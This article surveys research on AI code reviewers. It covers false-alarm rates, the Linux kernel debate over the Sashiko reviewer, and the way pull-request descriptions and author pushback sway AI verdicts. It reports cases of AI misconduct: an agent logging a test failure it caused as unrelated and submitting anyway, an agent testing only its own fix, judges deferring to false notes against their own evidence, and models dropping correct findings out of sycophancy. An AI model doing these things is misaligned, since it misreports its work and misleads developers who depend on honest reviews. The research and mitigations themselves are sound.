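Even a false-alarm rate of 5.9% makes a noticeable share of rejections wrong when bugs are uncommon. Farrag calculates that if 10 programs in 100 are buggy, a reviewer asked to explain and fix would reject 9.9 buggy programs and 5.3 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections would be wrong. With the labels from the first audit, that share is 59%. If 30 programs in 100 are buggy, the shares fall to 12% and 27%, respectively.

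Asking the models for explanations and fixes produces more false alarms, but when the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the task's tests 93% of the time. If 10 of 100 programs were buggy, asking for explanations and fixes would add two false alarms and supply about nine fixes that pass the tests. That seems worthwhile if a person reads the explanations, but not if an automated system uses only the verdict.

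Using a stronger model can reduce false alarms more than changing the instructions. After the first audit, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of correct programs when asked to explain and fix, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%. Permission to run code helped less than one might expect. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, run programs as it reviewed them, and it still rejected 26 of 143 correct HumanEval programs. The agent used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews of correct and buggy programs. In 168 of those, it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it never tested whether the fault it reported was real.

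These programs are short, self-contained functions, and the models rejected about 99% of the buggy ones. The false-alarm rate could be quite different on real pull requests, where the best reviewer in CRBugBench found only 72% of the known bugs.

### When someone acts on the review

A false alarm wastes some of a developer's time, and if the developer believes it, the "fix" can break working code. Farrag ran 121 fixes that models had proposed for programs that still counted as correct after all the checks, and 35 of them (29%) failed the tests or didn't run at all. In Xiang and colleagues' contest experiment, GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs while reviewing them.

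A reasonable comment can also do harm if whoever acts on it changes too much. The AI company Imbue built a chain of three agents, in which one wrote a bug fix, another reviewed it and a third acted on the review. In one test, reported in *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), Imbue chose 15 tasks on which the first agent's code already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues on eight of them, asking for more tests on six and pointing to a logic error or a possible run-time failure on the other two. After the third agent acted on these comments, one of the 15 programs failed tests it had previously passed.

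One regression in 15 tasks is consistent with a true regression rate anywhere from under 1% to about 30%. Across Imbue's wider set of tasks, the average score showed no statistically significant change. The test is more useful for showing how the damage happens than for estimating how often it does.

In the case Imbue describes most fully, Claude Opus correctly fixed how a web browser reads colour values. The reviewer reasonably asked for tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also rewrote the rounding code, and an existing test began to fail. Sonnet logged the failure as unrelated to its changes and submitted the code anyway.

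Longer comments made this overreach worse. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when it saw the reviewer's full reasoning and 19 when it saw only a summary. For Opus, the averages were 11 and 9. On one task, Sonnet edited four lines of source code after reading the summary, and its score stayed the same. After reading the full version, it restructured eight files, and the number of tests passed fell from 16 out of 17 to 8. Imbue found that letting Sonnet skip doubtful issues, for example by telling it to address an issue "when confident", was enough to eliminate its worst regressions.

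### What developers do with AI comments

Developers' replies on public projects give some idea of how often people who know the code think the comments are wrong. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied comments by CodeRabbit's AI reviewer in 239 open-source projects on GitHub. They collected 31,073 comments that developers had replied to, classified 297 by hand and used GPT-5.1 to classify the rest. Developers accepted 36.4% of the suggestions and rejected 56.3%. The other 7.3% started a discussion among the developers.

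False alarms in the strict sense accounted for 43% of the rejections, or about 24% of all the comments that drew a reply. In one, CodeRabbit flagged an endless loop in code that loads pages of results, but the loop couldn't occur because the server controlled when loading stopped. In another 42% of the rejections, the comment was valid but the developer didn't want the change, either as a matter of taste or because the imperfect code was deliberate. One developer turned down a request for error handling because the code was an early prototype. The remaining rejections concerned problems that someone had already dealt with or that lay outside the purpose of the pull request.

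The study's main weakness is that more than 90% of the 332,693 comments CodeRabbit had posted in these projects got no reply. Developers may fix the code when they agree with a comment or ignore it when they disagree, without replying in either case, so the true acceptance rate could be higher or lower than 36%. The data also stop in September 2025. Acceptance had been rising by about half a percentage point a month since the tool's release two years earlier, and today's models are much stronger.

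AI reviewers do better when measured by how often someone marks their comments as resolved on GitHub. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), by Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, covers 54,713 AI review comments in 341 Python projects. The rates were 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex.

A developer can mark a comment as resolved because it was wrong, though, just to clear it off the page. The opposite error happens too. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that in 114 of them the developer had accepted the suggestion without marking it. In another 112, the developer defended the code as intentional, and in 67 the suggestion was incorrect. (The title comes from one developer's reply to Copilot.)

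The rates also do not show that Copilot is the most accurate of the three. Only 18% of its resolved comments were about functional defects, compared with 88% for Cursor and Codex. Many of Copilot's were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code, and developers can often accept such advice with little thought.

The same researchers cite two earlier studies that offer a rough baseline. Goldman and colleagues found that 60% to 70% of AI comments stayed unresolved. Sun and colleagues found that AI review tools varied considerably in effectiveness, and that comments led to changes more often when they were short and included code snippets, or when a developer had requested the review. Cynthia and colleagues similarly found that a ready-made code suggestion was the strongest predictor that developers would resolve a comment, and that they were less likely to act on long ones. The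 comparison with Goldman and colleagues suggests that AI comments have become more useful, but the projects and tools are too different to show by how much.

### The dispute over Sashiko

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, argued publicly in 2026 about who should have to deal with false alarms. They propose changes, called patches, by email, often several in a series, and the maintainers of each part of the kernel decide which to accept. On 17 March, Google engineer Roman Gushchin (2026) announced an AI reviewer in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. It reads every patch sent to the main mailing list and several others.

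Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed and developers later fixed. It found 53% of them. He wrote that false alarms were much harder to measure, but that Sashiko was "rarely dead wrong", though it sometimes raised trivial points. *Sashiko*, a press report, quotes the project's authors as saying that limited manual checks put the false-positive rate "well within 20 percent range", with most of those cases in a grey area.

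Gushchin wanted a set of changes that experts had vetted as perfect, so that he could measure the false-alarm rate properly. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), a maintainer of the kernel's memory-management code, joked that such changes might not exist, and certainly not among his own. Farrag's audit suggests that he had a point, since it found bugs even in short exercises that researchers had used as model answers. Stoakes found Sashiko useful but noisy, and thought its false-alarm rate had to come down before it sent reviews by email.

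Andrew Morton, the lead maintainer for memory management, was keener. *The role of LLMs in patch review*, an article on the Linux development news site LWN, reports that the argument began in the discussion of a set of patches that tidied up a single function. Morton wrote that he wouldn't apply a series until its authors had resolved or "convincingly refuted" all of Sashiko's questions. Pedro Falcato (2026), another developer, objected that the kernel didn't even require its human experts to review a patch before it went in. He argued that Sashiko should stay optional unless it was better than the maintainers.

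Morton (2026) replied that the first rule was not to add bugs, and that a tool that was right half the time was worth checking. He also searched for his own emails that mentioned Sashiko and counted how patch authors had answered. In 22 cases they said their code needed changes, in two they said it didn't, and one answer was unclear. Another 10 to 15 hadn't replied yet.

Stoakes (2026) drew a different conclusion from the same count. If ten authors hadn't replied, then 22 of 35 reviews, or 63%, had led to a change. But a review counted as a success if just one of its comments was right, and in his experience only about half of the comments were valid.

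Both figures can be correct. Suppose each comment has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that a review contains at least one valid point is then 50% with one comment, 75% with two, and 88% with three. A tool can look better on the per-review measure simply by making more comments. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an analysis by someone who works on Linux at Microsoft, extracted 466 findings from roughly 200 reviews of memory-management patches, a little over two per review.

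The rate that matters depends on what people have to do with the review. An author deciding whether to open it cares about the chance that it contains something useful, which is what Morton measured. But under Morton's rule the author has to answer every comment, and a maintainer may have to judge the answers, so their work depends on the share of comments that are wrong. If that share is 50%, half of that work goes on refuting mistakes.

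Stoakes also pointed out that Sashiko can raise new points each time it reads the same patches, so an author might never finish answering. Many reported problems were so complicated that only an expert could judge them, and the experts were already overworked. A newcomer might keep rewriting good code to satisfy invented objections. He proposed that the maintainers of each area decide how to use the tool and consider only serious findings they could easily confirm. Gushchin agreed that it was unreasonable to demand an answer to every point an AI raises, but he thought it reasonable to demand one for critical and high-severity findings.

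Some of the irritation probably came from true comments about bugs that the patch's author hadn't introduced. The Microsoft analysis found that about 9% of Sashiko's findings concerned bugs that were in the code before the patch. Four in five reviews contained no such findings, but in the rest they took up 28% of the text on average. The analysis didn't check whether any of the findings were correct.

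Readers of the LWN article debated whether false alarms might make the kernel worse. One argued that a reviewer that catches half the bugs could still do net harm if its convincing mistakes led developers to introduce more bugs. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, thought this worry was overblown, having never seen Sashiko insist on a bug that wasn't there. The kernel developer Paolo Bonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, wrote that most colleagues he had talked to found the false-alarm rate acceptable. He noted that human reviewers also raise false positives, which people call questions.

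Later reports are just as mixed. In June, a developer who checked Sashiko's review of a 37-patch series found that it had mostly failed to take the whole series into account. For example, it reported a missing optimisation that a later patch added. In *Citation Needed* (2026), a talk proposed for a kernel developers' conference in October, Fuad Tabba of Google says that Sashiko finds real bugs but, in difficult parts of the kernel, also reports faults based on hardware details that don't exist. He considers such a finding worse than a missed bug, because it is plausible enough that a maintainer has to spend time disproving it.

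At least one part of memory management, the memory-monitoring component DAMON, leaned towards voluntary use. A guideline proposed for it in April "encouraged" authors to check the AI reviews and share their opinions but didn't require them to. In May, LWN's *Leading items* (2026) reported that Morton was preparing to step down as maintainer.

### Making the reviewer prove its findings

By November, many of Sashiko's reviews were going unanswered. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) report in *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* that only 21.2% of Sashiko's review emails get a reply, and cite an evaluation of 48 discussions that found 16 incorrect reviews. They argue that maintainers need a program that triggers the bug, because a written explanation leaves them to work out whether the failure can happen.

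They built a system, ReproCue, that tries to write such programs. It first learns from old kernel bugs which steps usually reproduce a fault in each part of the kernel. Then, given a new review, one agent writes a program to trigger the reported bug while another sets up a suitable version of the kernel in a virtual machine. If the attempt fails, the agents use the error messages to adjust the program or the setup and try again. For 100 recent Sashiko reviews, ReproCue produced 49 working demonstrations, compared with 10 for an earlier agent. In one case it took about an hour, whereas developers on the mailing list had taken about 50 hours after the written review to agree that the bug was real.

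Maintainers confirmed 69.4% of the reports that came with a demonstration, against 9.3% of Sashiko's text-only reports. Most of the text-only reports got no reply, so the lower figure doesn't mean that 91% of them were false. The comparison also overstates how much a demonstration persuades people, because ReproCue is more likely to produce one when the bug is real. But that filtering is itself useful to a maintainer with too much to read.

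A maintainer who ignored every report without a demonstration would miss some real bugs. When Wu and colleagues tested ReproCue on two sets of known kernel bugs, it produced demonstrations for only 68% of one set and 60% of the other.

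## How the description of a change sways the verdict

Suppose two developers submit the same one-line delivery fix to the same AI reviewer. One describes it as "Fix delivery charge at exactly £50". The other uses the same description but adds "Tested on all order sizes and approved by the payments team". If the reviewer tells the first developer that the mobile app has its own copy of the rule but passes the second developer's change without comment, the description has changed the verdict on identical code. This is called a framing effect.

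The reviewer can't ignore the description, because it states the intent. The diff shows "greater than 50" becoming "50 or more", but the reviewer can't tell from the code which of the two the shop promised its customers. The reviewer has to take the intent from the author, but a description can also make claims about quality, which the reviewer is supposed to check. Review tools often pass both to the model. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review tool PR-Agent gives its model the title, branch name and description of a pull request, and that CodeRabbit includes commit messages too. Good descriptions may also help human reviewers. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that people responded faster to AI-written pull requests with well-structured descriptions, though those may simply have been easier changes.

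### A false note to a judge that can check

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges that can run code are still misled by false claims when they assess other agents' finished work. The judges could also read a full record of what the agent had done, query databases and inspect files. Each assessed about 980 pieces of work from five collections of tasks, covering databases, files, web research, command-line work, and bug fixes in open-source projects. Automatic checks established whether each task had succeeded.

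Each judge gave three verdicts on a piece of work, and the researchers took the majority. They then repeated this with one sentence added to the judge's instructions. The added sentence stated that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently determined that it met all the requirements, or that it left some unmet. It always contradicted the judge's original majority verdict and gave no evidence.

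| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy if notes contradict only correct verdicts | Accuracy if notes contradict every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

The last column is higher than the one before it because a note that contradicts a wrong verdict sometimes leads the model to correct it. Sonnet's 81 corrections offset its 78 new errors. Opus was the most accurate judge without a note and the least accurate when notes contradicted its correct verdicts. A team that chooses a reviewer by its score on a benchmark without notes could therefore end up with the most suggestible one.

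Some of these reversals probably happened by chance, since a model's verdicts vary from run to run. But the wording of the note clearly mattered. A note from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work overturned 8% of correct verdicts, while the note from the confident expert overturned 26%.

Three people independently classified 97 harmful reversals. By majority vote, the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it in 73% of them, investigated less than before in 18%, and made up a reason in 9%. In one case of the first kind, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it ran much the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the work, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

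The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps to investigate, although this may be because hard cases take longer and also leave more room for doubt.

### What makes a note persuasive

Brown and colleagues then varied the note, using only Sonnet 4.6 and only notes that alleged faults. They gave the judge failed pieces of work and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and it marked the ones it found. After adding a note, they measured the share of the remaining kinds that it marked. A score of 100% would mean that it marked every kind of error on the list.

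Telling the judge that the errors were present scored 46% to 65%, depending on the grammar of the sentence, while asking it to check for the same errors scored 22% to 24%. A claim scored 80% when attributed to a domain expert, 62% with no source, and 38% when attributed to an earlier AI judge. Changing "definitely" to "possibly" cut the score from 62% to 22%.

Placement also mattered. The same note scored 77% in the judge's standing instructions, 66% in a user's message at the end, and 43% as a line in the record of the agent's work. If this holds for code review, a tool that pastes the author's description into the reviewer's instructions gives that description more influence than a tool that presents it as part of the material under review. An author who wants a real check would do better to write "please check the rounding" than "the rounding is correct".

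### Condemning good work or passing bad work

On four of the five collections, Brown and colleagues found that a false note that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a false note that it had succeeded. These AI judges were therefore more easily led to reject good work than to approve bad work, although the usual worry about AI reviewers is that they will approve whatever someone tells them is fine.

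| Tasks | Good work condemned after a note of failure | Bad work passed after a note of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Terminal | 28% | 5% |
| Bug fixes (SWE-Bench-Verified) | 21% | 36% |

In code review, a mistaken warning from another tool or an earlier reviewer could likewise lead the AI to reject a sound change. This would add to the false alarms developers already deal with.

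The exception is the collection most like code review. Brown and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models may have seen this popular benchmark in training, and the agents' records contained passing tests, which may have made a pass verdict harder to overturn. The effect on these bug fixes also varied by judge. The notes overturned 3% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 37% of Opus's, though Sonnet was judging work by its own model and may have favoured it.

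A second study also suggests the opposite for code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models from four companies whether functions written in C or C++ had security flaws. They gave the models notes written like a program-analysis tool's output. Some notes falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present (false assurances) or that an existing check was missing (false alarms). One DeepSeek model detected 75% of the flawed functions with true notes, but 64% with false assurances about the same operations. Detection fell by 13 to 19 percentage points for four of seven newer models.

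False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The DeepSeek model even cleared more of the repaired functions after a false alarm (79% versus 67%), because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

The two studies may disagree because their notes differ in how easy they are to disprove. A model can refute "this check is missing" by finding the check, but it would have a much harder time refuting an expert who says only that some requirement is unmet.

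Authors usually describe their changes in reassuring terms, so in ordinary code review the larger risk is probably that a bad change passes. The few cases in CRBugBench where agents accepted faulty code after reading a confident description fit this view. Evidence on deliberate misuse also fits. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos et al., 2026) found that text accompanying a change can lead deployed AI reviewers to pass known vulnerabilities.

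Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models, varying the supposed author of the code, the wording of the task and the result of an earlier analysis. The wording had the largest average effect (33.2%, against 23.5% for the earlier result and 18.4% for the author). Alarming cues, such as saying that a junior developer wrote the code, generally made models flag more flawed code, but also more sound code by nearly the same amount, so precision barely changed. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw.

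### Superficial cues and unstated reasons

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), Moon, Hwang and colleagues had found similar weaknesses in older models. They took correct and incorrect solutions to programming problems in five languages and changed them in six ways that didn't affect how the programs behaved. The simplest change was to add the comment "correct code". On Python programs, this raised the share of correct solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised from 64% to 83%, but lowered the share of incorrect ones that the model caught from 81% to 65%. A comment that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 87% to 60%. Even long, random variable names usually made the models more lenient.

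Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging helped only modestly. It cut the average effect of the cues on incorrect programs from 8.4 points to 4.1, but accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 72% to 67%.

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) found similar effects when models chose the better of two pieces of code. On hard repair tasks, the small open model Qwen3-4B picked the right answer 43% of the time. When a note called that answer a "refined revision" of the other, the figure rose to 62%. When the wrong answer had the same label, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

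A model's explanation may not reveal that a description swayed its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of answers or stories labelled with a source or date. Swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" on two factual answers changed how often GPT-4o chose the first one by 30 percentage points, yet neither model's written reasons mentioned a label. These tasks didn't involve code. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six models, again found that models almost never acknowledged the labels, with two exceptions. On factual questions, Gemma 3 mentioned the date labels in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but the labels still swayed both models.

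Newer models' explanations sometimes cite the note as the reason for the verdict, as the judge that openly deferred to the expert shows. That helps less in code review, where the reviewer may drop a finding without leaving any explanation to read.

### What current tools do

A small test from December 2026 is more encouraging. In *AI に「確認済み」と書いたコードを渡すと、AI のレビューは甘くなるのか*, suwa_nobu planted five defects in a 112-line order-processing program. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each reviewed it 20 times, five times without a note and 15 times with one of three false reassurances. The strongest was that the code had run for six months without a bug report, that it had passed all its tests, and that another AI had reviewed it and found no problems.

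Claude Code and Gemini CLI found all five defects every time. Codex missed one defect in two of its 20 runs, and one of those runs had no note. The tools found nearly everything even without a note, so the test can't show what would happen with harder bugs.

The notes did change other parts of the reviews. Claude Code had previously listed two to four minor problems per review beyond the planted defects, but it stopped listing them after reading that another AI had found nothing. With the strongest note, Codex rated 10 of 23 planted defects as minor, up from 5 of 24 without a note. A team that fixes only serious findings could therefore leave a bug unfixed even though the reviewer had found it.

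### Reading the code before the claims

The usual remedy is to have the AI reviewer read the code and record its findings before it sees the author's description, then review the code again with the description. A person should check any finding that disappears after the second reading. Anthropic's engineers already do something similar by not showing the reviewing agent the conversation that produced the code.

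Telling the reviewer to distrust earlier verdicts is simpler, but it also makes the reviewer discard good information. When Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet this instruction, the note overturned 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong ones instead of 30%. Liu and Gao found that instructions didn't reliably help. They had more success when the model checked each claim against the code in a separate step and was then shown which claims had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances, without lowering it when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

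A blind first reading takes an extra run of the model, and it can miss bugs that are visible only to someone who knows what the code should do. suwa_nobu found an example by accident. On Windows, Codex sometimes read the program's Japanese comments, which stated what each function should do, as garbled characters. In all 15 of those runs, it missed a defect that it needed the comments to detect. The garbling reduced detection far more than any of the false reassurances did. A team can reduce this risk by including a plain statement of the requirement in the first reading, such as "delivery is free on orders of £50 or more", and withholding only the claims that the change is tested, approved or correct.

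## How an AI reviewer is talked out of a correct judgement

Suppose an AI reviewer reads the online shop's delivery fix and reports that the mobile app has its own copy of the rule, which still charges customers who spend exactly £50. The author replies, "No, the app gets its total from the server. This is fine." She is wrong, and she hasn't opened the app's code. The model thanks her for the clarification and withdraws the finding, although it has already read the file that proves the finding correct.

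An AI reviewer makes a false reversal when it gives up a correct judgement after a mistaken objection. It still has to be able to back down, because code authors are often right when they object, as Lin and colleagues found with CodeRabbit.

Real replies vary in how much information they give the reviewer to verify. In one discussion quoted by Cynthia and colleagues, a developer answered a warning by saying that the necessary check was four lines above. A reviewer can look there and withdraw the warning if the check exists. Another developer wrote only, "I don't think there's a bug here", which gives the reviewer nothing new to verify.

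### Why models give way

The usual explanation is that models learn to agree during training. AI developers show people several answers from a model, ask which they prefer, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them over a more accurate one, the training rewards agreement.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) briefly reviews earlier research on sycophancy. Perez and colleagues documented it on a large scale in 2023, and Sharma and colleagues later traced it to this training signal. Laban and colleagues found that just asking "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven classification tasks.

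Those results are from older models, and current ones differ widely. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral dilemmas. Each model judged an action wrong or acceptable, read one line of pushback and answered again. The study subtracted the changes in answers that occurred even without the pushback. Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer in CRBugBench, hardly changed its judgements.

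The other models' rankings depended on the kind of pushback. A fairly confident statement of the opposite opinion changed GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38 percentage points, but a mild challenge that named no alternative changed them by only 5. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts changed by 13 and 22 points respectively. Across the models, sensitivity to one kind of pushback barely predicted sensitivity to the other, so a reviewer that resists "are you sure?" might still give way to "I think this is fine".

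### The same argument as a reply and as a comparison

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) asked why models that give in easily to users can still judge arguments well. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense. For each model, they collected questions that another model had answered differently, choosing them so that the first model was right about half the time.

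They then presented the other model's answer and full reasoning either as a follow-up message from the user or side by side with the first answer. In the side-by-side format, the model saw the question and both answers together and had to choose the more accurate one. Seven of the eight models adopted the opposing answer more often when it came as a follow-up. The table shows how often five of the models gave up a correct answer.

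| Model | As a user's reply | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |

The argument was the same both times, so its quality can't explain the gap. A likely reason is that the model is judging two answers in a side-by-side comparison, while in a conversation it is responding to the person it has learned to please. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, and GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern. Kim and Khashabi also noticed that when models changed their answer to match the user's, they distorted or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit it and seldom apologised.

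The tone of a rebuttal could matter more than its reasoning. Models gave up 45% of their correct answers after a formal rebuttal with full reasoning, but 76% after a user wrote, for example, "The answer should be C." Some models may have read that sentence as an instruction. The models gave up only 16% when they were asked to assess the bare answer "C" instead.

A review tool could apply this result by giving the finding and the author's objection to a fresh run of the model and asking which is right. In the experiment, models were best at separating good objections from bad ones in the side-by-side set-up, where they changed wrong answers 25 percentage points more often than correct ones, compared with 17 points after the blunt assertion. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and models from 2025, so the size of the benefit for code is unknown.

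### Challenging a judge after it has decided

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested whether a model would keep to its verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each chose the better of two chatbot answers for 100 prompts. Repeating the question changed only 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none.

The researchers then challenged each verdict by arguing for the answer the judge had rejected, and 49% of verdicts changed. The most effective challenge was saying that outside experts disagreed, which changed 74%. Among the reversals they could compare with human preferences, 64% moved away from the answer people preferred.

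The effect was much weaker in a second, counterbalanced test. Here the researchers chose which answer to argue for regardless of the judge's verdict, so about half the challenges agreed with it. The judge changed 19.4% of its verdicts, or 31.7% when the challenge cited experts.

Half the challenges now agreed with the judge, which might account for the rate falling by about half, but judges also changed their verdicts less often when the challenge contradicted them, about 18% of the time compared with the original 49%. The published totals imply that about 9% of all verdicts moved towards the answer the challenge favoured and about 11% moved away from it. In this version, being challenged seems to have made the judges change verdicts without steering them towards a particular answer. That could still be a problem in code review, where a challenged reviewer may drop a correct finding.

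Verdicts were easiest to overturn when the case was close. In the first test, 75% of verdicts changed when the two judges had initially disagreed, compared with 43% when they had agreed. Huang and Zhang found that the effect of pushback was about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers were split. An AI reviewer may therefore be most likely to back down about a subtle bug that it reports on some runs and misses on others.

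AI reviewers sometimes change their verdicts without any objection from the code's author. When Farrag had models review correct programs a second time, with no objection raised, the models reversed 28 of their 167 initial rejections. Those rejections were false alarms, which may be less stable than correct findings, but any test of sycophancy still needs a comparison run with no objection.

### A bare complaint about a sound patch

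In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), Bui, who works at Google, tested five of the company's Gemini models on patches from two collections of coding sessions, SWE-Together and SWE-Interact. Each model judged whether a patch met each requirement of its task. A simulated user then made a short complaint, without a failing test or other evidence, and the model judged the same patch against the requirements again.

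The main measure covers cases where a model had correctly judged that the patch satisfied a requirement. The models reversed 744 of these 6,074 judgements, or 12.2%.

| Gemini model | False reversals, SWE-Together | False reversals, SWE-Interact |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.4% | 8.6% |
| 3.5 Flash | 22.6% | 14.7% |
| 3.6 Flash | 13.2% | 13.3% |
| 3.8 Flash | 12.7% | 6.6% |
| 4.0 Argon | 8.9% | 10.4% |

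Stronger models kept their correct judgements more often on SWE-Together, but not on SWE-Interact, where Argon, the strongest model, did worse than the weakest. The 28.4% figure is also based on only 88 judgements, so these results are weak evidence that better models will solve the problem.

The complaint also lowered the models' stated confidence by about the same amount whether their judgement was right or wrong, so it did not help them find their mistakes. The strongest models lost slightly more confidence about requirements that the patch satisfied.

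It is reasonable for an AI reviewer to lose some confidence when a user objects. Bui describes the ideal response with Bayes' rule, which combines the model's earlier evidence with the information in the user's reply. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that a requirement is met, which is odds of 19 to 1. If users are twice as likely to complain when a requirement is unmet as when it is met, a complaint halves the odds to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%, so the reviewer should keep its verdict.

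### Writing down the evidence before reading the reply

Bui's remedy, Thinking-in-Bets, takes its name from a book by Annie Duke, who advises people to write down what they believe, why, and how sure they are before they learn how a decision turned out. The model makes a similar private record before it reads the user's reply. In the delivery example, it would work like this:

1. The model lists three to ten claims about the work, each with a probability and the evidence for it. One might be "a basket of exactly £50 gets free delivery on the website", with a probability of 0.95 and a passing test as evidence. Another might be "the mobile app applies the same rule", at 0.4 and marked as a guess. The model also lists approaches it has ruled out.
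2. It reads the reply and works out which claims the reply is about. It leaves the others alone.
3. If a claim has a probability of at least 0.5 and the reply is vague, the model keeps its work and asks which case failed. If the reply describes a specific failure, the model checks it.
4. If the claim is below 0.5, the model fixes the problem when the reply is specific. When the reply is vague and could refer to several weak claims, it asks one question before changing anything.
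5. After any check, the model updates the probability and changes the work only if it is now below 0.5.

With this procedure, the models reversed one of 6,130 correct judgements, or 0.02%.

Bui also describes a case in which a model itself wrote the code, for a feature that keeps cookies when a program logs in to a website. The code passed all 153 hidden tests, but a simulated user then complained that the cookie handling didn't "seem right" and told the agent to redo it. The standard agent apologised and rewrote the code, which broke three tests. The agent using Thinking-in-Bets had recorded a passing test and 95% confidence, so it left the code alone and asked which case needed changing.

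An agent seems to need to write the record before it reads the criticism, though Bui's clearest test of this used reports and calculations, not code reviews. In 75 trials across the five models, the draft was sound and the user's criticism was mistaken. Standard agents spoiled 41 of these drafts, agents that wrote the record after reading the criticism spoiled 34, and agents that wrote it beforehand spoiled nine. Bui attributes the difference to agents writing a weaker record that agrees with the criticism once they have read it.

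An explanation or a confidence score alone doesn't offer the same protection. When Huang and Zhang put a model's own written reasons before its moral verdict, the effect of pushback fell by only about three points on average. Much of that reduction remained when they replaced the reasons with filler that claimed careful thought but contained no argument. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), which tested older and mostly small models, models abandoned 4,902 correct answers under persuasion when they had to state their confidence and 4,595 when they didn't.

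An agent can also get its record wrong. In one of Bui's sessions, an agent had met all six goals and held firm after a vague complaint. When it next updated its record, it cited that complaint as evidence that the code needed revision. After a second complaint it rewrote the code, and the new version failed five of the six goals.

### What standing firm costs

A model that ignores every objection makes no false reversals, but it also never corrects a mistake. Bui therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of mistaken objections that the model resists and the share of valid objections that it acts on successfully.

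Suppose a reviewer receives 100 mistaken objections and 100 valid ones. If it keeps its judgement after 80 of the mistaken ones and makes the right correction after 70 of the valid ones, its balanced accuracy is (80% + 70%) / 2 = 75%. A reviewer that never changes its judgement scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, and so does one that changes its judgement after every objection and makes the right correction after every valid one.

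Bui compared four approaches on 476 difficult exam questions. The user gave a misleading hint about a correct answer half the time and pointed out a real mistake the other half. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Gemini model | No special instruction | Strongest order to be stubborn | Stand firm unless there is new evidence | Thinking-in-Bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 56.9% | 61.3% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
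| 3.5 Flash | 69.1% | 73.7% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| 3.6 Flash | 70.4% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 76.1% |
| 3.8 Flash | 71.6% | 79.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% |

When Bui told the models more forcefully to be stubborn, they resisted more misleading hints but also rejected more valid ones. Thinking-in-Bets matched or beat every other approach on every model, but it never beat the one-line rule to stand firm unless there is new evidence by more than three points. In the patch reviews, that rule alone removed between 62% and 93% of false reversals, depending on the model and benchmark. A team could probably get much of the benefit by adding the rule to a reviewer's instructions.

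The rule had a drawback, though, while code was still unfinished. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, agents with the rule made no change after 6 of 11 valid bug reports. Agents using Thinking-in-Bets attempted a fix after all 11, and standard agents did so after all 14 of theirs.

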